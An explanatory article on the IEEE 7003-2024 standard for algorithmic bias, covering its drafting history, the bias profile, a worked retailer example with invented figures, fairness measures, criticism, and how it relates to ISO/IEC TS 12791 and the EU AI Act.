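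The published standard has an annex on culture but none on law or psychology. The IEEE P7003 Working Group's *P7003 Draft Agenda* (2022) for 1 December still included both in the outline. Within the following two years, the group must therefore have removed them or moved what it wanted to keep. Ageing legal text and the lack of an author for human factors are likely reasons, but no available record gives the actual reasons.

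The use cases also lost support. In June 2022 the group put off a decision on them and noted that its list relied too heavily on machine learning. In September it called for three good examples. In October one member suggested leaving use cases for a future project, while others thought a single example might still help readers. The December outline has no heading for them.

### Late authorisation and approval

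The 2018 paper estimated that the standard would be published in about 2020, and in November 2018 the group was aiming for the last quarter of 2019. At that point much of the draft was still missing or informative rather than normative, and volunteers were writing it alongside their jobs. In September 2021, the group learned that its authorisation would run to the end of 2023, and it reported no progress on any section since the previous month.

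The changes of aim caused a further delay. Jennifer Costley of the New York Academy of Sciences had reminded the group in 2019 that a standard's printed scope must be identical to the scope in its PAR. The life-cycle approach no longer fitted the 2017 PAR, so the group had to cut its draft back or amend the PAR. It voted in September 2022 to amend the PAR and hoped to have the new text ready for a committee meeting in January. IEEE's standards board did not consider the amendment until 21 September 2023, when it made approval conditional on adding the sponsoring committee's response to reviewers' comments (IEEE SA, 2023). At the same meeting, P7003 received a second extension, to 31 December 2024.

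The IEEE P7003 Working Group's website has an index, *Meeting Agenda & Minutes*, with headings for meetings in 2023 and 2024. Without the minutes themselves, there is no account of how members settled the final wording or answered the ballot comments. Just after IEEE issued its 2024 standard on fail-safe design, someone signing as mu wrote in a forum post that P7003 was in a "comment response period".

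On 10 December 2024 the board's review committee recommended Draft 1.5 for approval, with Weger present as a guest. The committee's minutes (IEEE SA, 2025) don't include a vote count for the ballot, though the draft must have reached the required 75%. The board approved the standard the next day, 20 days before the project's authorisation expired.

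## What the published standard requires and where it stops

IEEE 7003-2024 describes a process for finding, judging and recording bias throughout a system's life. Most of its clauses apply to what it calls an autonomous intelligent system (AIS). IEEE's stated scope covers AI that follows explicit symbolic rules, AI that learns patterns from data, and mixtures of the two.

### Wanted bias, unwanted bias and the bias profile

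The standard uses "bias" as a neutral term for differences in treatment, both wanted and unwanted. Bias is wanted if it serves the system's function or corrects another bias, and unwanted if it impairs the function or harms stakeholders. For example, a shop's recommendation system is supposed to favour products that suit the customer, which is wanted bias. If it regularly gives worse recommendations to blind customers, that bias is unwanted.

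The two definitions can overlap. A system built to raise sales might show its best offers to the customers who spend the most. This serves the system's function but may harm poorer customers, so the same bias is both wanted and unwanted. The standard has no numerical rule for settling such a conflict, so the organisation has to make the decision and justify it in the bias profile.

IEEE describes the standard as centring on this running record. An organisation starts the record when it plans a system, so someone who joins the project years later can find out why the developers chose a data set or accepted a difference between groups.

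### One recommendation system, step by step

In 2018, Koene and colleagues imagined an online retailer with visually impaired customers. The same example can illustrate the steps of the published standard. All the figures below are invented.

The retailer's system shows each customer a list of ten products. A list counts as useful if the customer finds at least one product on it worth opening. The retailer has set aside the records of 10,000 customers for testing. It knows from a survey that 4% of its customers have visual impairments, so it expects about 400 of them in the test set.

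| Invented test data | Customers with visual impairments | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| First test set | 100 | 9,900 |
| Corrected test set | 400 | 9,600 |
| Useful lists in the corrected set | 180 (45%) | 6,720 (70%) |

The organisation begins with requirements, stating what the system is for, where people will use it and which differences in treatment it intends. The retailer writes in the profile that the system should favour products similar to a customer's past purchases, because these are more likely to be relevant. It also records the system's application boundaries, which are the conditions it has designed and checked the system for. Here, those are adult customers buying household goods. If the marketing department later wants to use the system for children's books, the entry shows that nobody has tested it for that.

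The next step is to identify the people and organisations affected by the system's outcomes, called impacted stakeholders, and those who affect the system, called influencing stakeholders. Customers are both, since they receive recommendations and their clicks shape later ones. The retailer also lists its suppliers, who lose sales if the system ranks their products low, and the managers who set its sales targets. It identifies customers with visual impairments as a group at particular risk, because many use screen readers, which read pages aloud.

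The retailer then compares its data with this list of stakeholders. It finds only 100 customers with visual impairments in the test set, a quarter of the expected number, and traces the shortage to the website's click-logging script, which misses many choices made with a screen reader. It records the shortage and its cause in the profile, along with a decision to recruit 300 more of these customers for testing. Increasing the sample from 100 to 400 reduces the margin of error for a 45% success rate from about 10 percentage points to about 5.

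Adding more of these customers to the training data might help less than the retailer expects. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced faults into the training data of seven data sets and tested the models on data without those faults. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records, changed its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, and varied how easily a model could infer group membership from other information. Missing records led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume. The damage could be far greater when outcomes were wrong and group membership was easy to infer.

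The retailer has both problems, because its faulty script leaves out some customers and records no interest from others in products they chose. More records from the same script would repeat the second error, so the retailer needs to repair the script and note in the profile which older records are unreliable. The study tested classification models, not recommendation systems, so it is only a rough guide here. It also doesn't weaken the case for a representative test set, since Ceccon and colleagues kept the disadvantaged group in their own test data because they needed it to measure the effects reliably.

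In the risk and impact assessment, the organisation works out whom the system could harm, how badly and how likely the harm is. The retailer judges that customers with visual impairments will probably miss offers and spend longer searching, and rates this harm as moderate. It plans to rank products with full text descriptions higher for customers who use screen readers. This is a wanted bias because it corrects another bias. The profile records the risk, the planned correction and the name of the manager who must sign for any remaining risk.

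The next step is to evaluate the design and the outputs. In the first test of the outputs, before the correction, 45% of customers with visual impairments get useful lists, compared with 70% of other customers. The overall rate is 69%, so a retailer that looked only at the average would see almost nothing wrong.

The result also depends on the measure of fairness. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, compared two measures that can be adapted to this case. Suppose the retailer will accept a score of up to 0.01 on either:

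- Statistical parity subgroup fairness multiplies the group's share of all customers by the gap between the overall success rate and the group's own. This gives 0.04 × (0.69 − 0.45) = 0.0096, and the system passes.
- Subgroup discrepancy compares the group's share of the useful lists (180 of 6,900, or 2.6%) with its share of the others (220 of 3,100, or 7.1%). The difference is about 0.045, and the system fails.

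Němeček and colleagues proved that the two measures always identify the same group as the worst treated, but the scores can be very different. The first measure gives little weight to small groups, and people with visual impairments are a small group in most shops. The retailer's profile should therefore state which measure the retailer used and why, preferably in an entry written before the results. Checking one characteristic at a time can also hide a problem. Older customers with visual impairments might do much worse than either older customers or customers with visual impairments overall, but the retailer may have too few of them for a reliable test.

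After the retailer repairs the script and changes the ranking, a new test gives 62% for customers with visual impairments. The manager signs for the remaining eight-point gap, explaining that some suppliers have not yet provided text descriptions.

Evaluation continues after launch because of drift, a gradual change that makes earlier test results unreliable. The customers may change, or the link between what they do and what they want may change (concept drift). Six months after launch, the retailer redesigns its website and the rate for customers with visual impairments falls to 51%. The profile records the date, the fall and its suspected cause, and the retailer goes back to the data step.

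### What conformance leaves open

The standard is voluntary, and IEEE does not certify systems against it. It sets no numerical threshold and does not prescribe a fairness measure or a remedy. IEEE (2025) lists false positive and false negative rates among the standard's index terms, but a company can conform without using either.

Other IEEE documents address some of these issues. IEEE (2022) issued a specification on algorithmic bias for its CertifAIEd programme before IEEE 7003-2024 was finished. A separate standard, IEEE 3198-2025 (IEEE, 2025), sets out several definitions of fairness in machine learning, ways to calculate the corresponding measures, and test cases. A company could use it for the evaluation step of IEEE 7003-2024 but would still have to decide which definition suited its system.

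Under a standard of this kind, a company can document everything and still launch an unfair system. The retailer could have recorded the original gap of 25 points, noted that text descriptions cost too much, obtained the manager's signature and launched, because the standard sets no maximum gap.

The standard leaves this open because context determines what makes a bias unwanted. A gap of 25 points is a nuisance in kettle recommendations but could lead to deaths in a system that decides which patients see a doctor first. A single limit for both would be too strict for the shop or too lax for the hospital.

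Other standards bodies have faced the same difficulty. According to *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 international technical report on bias in AI, does not define fairness because it depends so heavily on social and ethical context. The technical report also sets no thresholds, so companies have to derive them from laws and from the values they choose. By contrast, *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes a fairness standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre that does set thresholds for identifying unfair bias.

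The duties to justify choices and sign for remaining risk partly answer the objection. A manager may hesitate to sign for a large gap, and a retailer with a signed entry cannot later plausibly claim that nobody knew about it. How much this matters depends on who sees the profile. According to IEEE's stated purpose, the standard "enables" a system's creators to tell users and regulators how the system uses bias. This is weaker than requiring them to publish the profile, and a company faces little pressure from a record it keeps internal.

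The argument from context explains why IEEE did not choose one threshold for everybody, but not why a company should be free to go without one. For systems that match people with jobs, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* that the operator set limits in advance. A result that crosses a limit triggers a correction, while smaller differences are logged and inform later decisions. If the retailer had set a limit of ten points, the first test would have stopped the launch and the second would not have. Forster and colleagues have not yet tried their design on a working system, but a company could add such limits to its bias profile without departing from the IEEE standard.

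They also point to earlier audits in which technical tests revealed problems that a review of documents alone may miss, such as poor performance for particular groups. This is a reason to judge a bias profile by the tests behind it rather than its length. One test they propose swaps gendered words in interview transcripts to see whether the software then extracts different skills. The retailer could similarly run the same customer history through its system with and without the signs of a screen reader.

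### Criticism and uptake

Published criticism of the standard by name is rare. The clearest example is in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, where Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025) reviewed 35 Dutch studies that used machine learning in public health. Most of the studies lacked an explicit discussion of fairness, results for separate groups and a clear account of possible harms. The three researchers mentioned IEEE 7003, a medical AI framework and the ethics guidance of two United Nations agencies as possible guidance. They judged that all of these "remain high-level" and lack practical tools for reporting bias in this kind of research, so they wrote their own list of ten questions.

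This is a fair description of a standard that leaves methods to its users, but it is a passing remark about several documents and did not come from testing this one. IEEE also wrote the standard for organisations that build systems, whereas Altamirano and colleagues wanted a reporting guide for scientific papers. They also warn that relying on a single measure can encourage "fairwashing", superficial claims of fairness without real change. So a compulsory threshold would have its own weakness, because a company could adjust its system to pass the chosen test and ignore everything else.

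Němeček and colleagues, who also cite the IEEE standard, call compliance frameworks for bias "typically vague", but the example they quote comes from the EU's AI Act, not from IEEE. Ceccon and colleagues make a similar complaint about laws and standards in general. They argue that vague wording keeps the rules flexible but leaves practitioners unable to tell how much work on bias is enough. They suggest a numerical "Data Bias Profile", which measures particular faults in a data set. It is unrelated to IEEE's bias profile, despite the similar name.

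There is little independent evidence of uptake. No known study has applied IEEE 7003-2024 to a working system, and no regulator or public buyer is known to require it. Some later work cites the standard, including *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, but this does not show that anyone has used it. *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering*, a review of AI in that field, reported that to its authors' knowledge IEEE had published no standards directly related to "Responsible AI". They may have meant the phrase narrowly, but the remark suggests that some engineers have not heard of the standard.

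Most of the visible interest comes from companies that sell related products or services. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that early adoption may help businesses reduce risk, and offered to test clients' systems for bias. Its phrase "these new requirements" could suggest that the standard is compulsory. Modulos announced in *Contributing to IEEE on Algorithmic Bias* (2026) that its AI governance software supports the standard alongside the AI Act and two other frameworks. Andrea Basso, a member of its advisory board, had contributed to the standard's text. Modulos does not name any customers that use this part of the software.

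Modulos also calls IEEE 7003-2024 the first international standard on algorithmic bias. That is true only in a narrow sense, because two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published a technical specification on treating unwanted bias in October 2024, several weeks before IEEE approved its standard.

### The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC TS 12791

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage training, validation and testing data suitably. They must examine the data for possible biases and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. *Standardised bias?* points out that the Act leaves much of the technical detail, including what counts as appropriate, to European standards bodies.

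These duties would not normally apply to the retailer, because the Act does not treat a shop's product recommendations as high-risk. They may well apply to a system that recommends candidates to employers. Its provider could use a bias profile to organise its evidence, since the profile covers the origin of the data, the affected groups and the corrections. But IEEE 7003-2024 does not give the system a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a system built to a standard meets the requirements which that standard covers. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, European harmonised standards give this presumption once the EU has published them in its Official Journal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the international AI standards from ISO and IEC don't give it either.

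The European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a project entry from DIN, the German standards body, dates the English version to November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design. It includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Like IEEE's standard, it therefore gives the companies concerned a part in deciding what is unwanted, although the Act's own requirements limit their choice.

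ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (October 2024), is more useful than the IEEE standard for a developer who has found a bias and wants to reduce it. The specification shares much with IEEE 7003-2024, including stakeholder identification, data checks, and monitoring after launch. It also has a clause on acceptance criteria and describes techniques for adjusting data, changing how a model learns, and handling models that another organisation has already trained. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, have approved the same text as a technical specification.

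| | IEEE 7003-2024 | ISO/IEC TS 12791 | prEN 18283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Published standard | Published technical specification | Draft European standard |
| Systems covered | Autonomous intelligent systems, with or without machine learning | Machine learning for classification and regression | AI systems, in the context of the AI Act |
| Main content | A process and a continuing record of decisions | Techniques for treating bias at each stage of a system's life | Concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias |
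| Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | No | No | Only if the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal |

The ISO/IEC specification is narrower than IEEE 7003-2024 and covers only machine learning used for classification or regression. Classification sorts cases into groups, such as customers who will or will not open a product, and regression predicts a number, such as the rating a customer will give. Many recommendation systems make these predictions, so the retailer could probably use some of the specification's techniques. A system that ran entirely on hand-written rules would fall outside the specification but could still come under IEEE 7003-2024.

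A company can use the documents together, applying the ISO/IEC techniques as remedies and recording in the bias profile why it chose them. It would have to work out for itself how the requirements correspond. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes this problem for cybersecurity, where a provider that follows both an international and a European standard must match their requirements without official confirmation that it has done so correctly.
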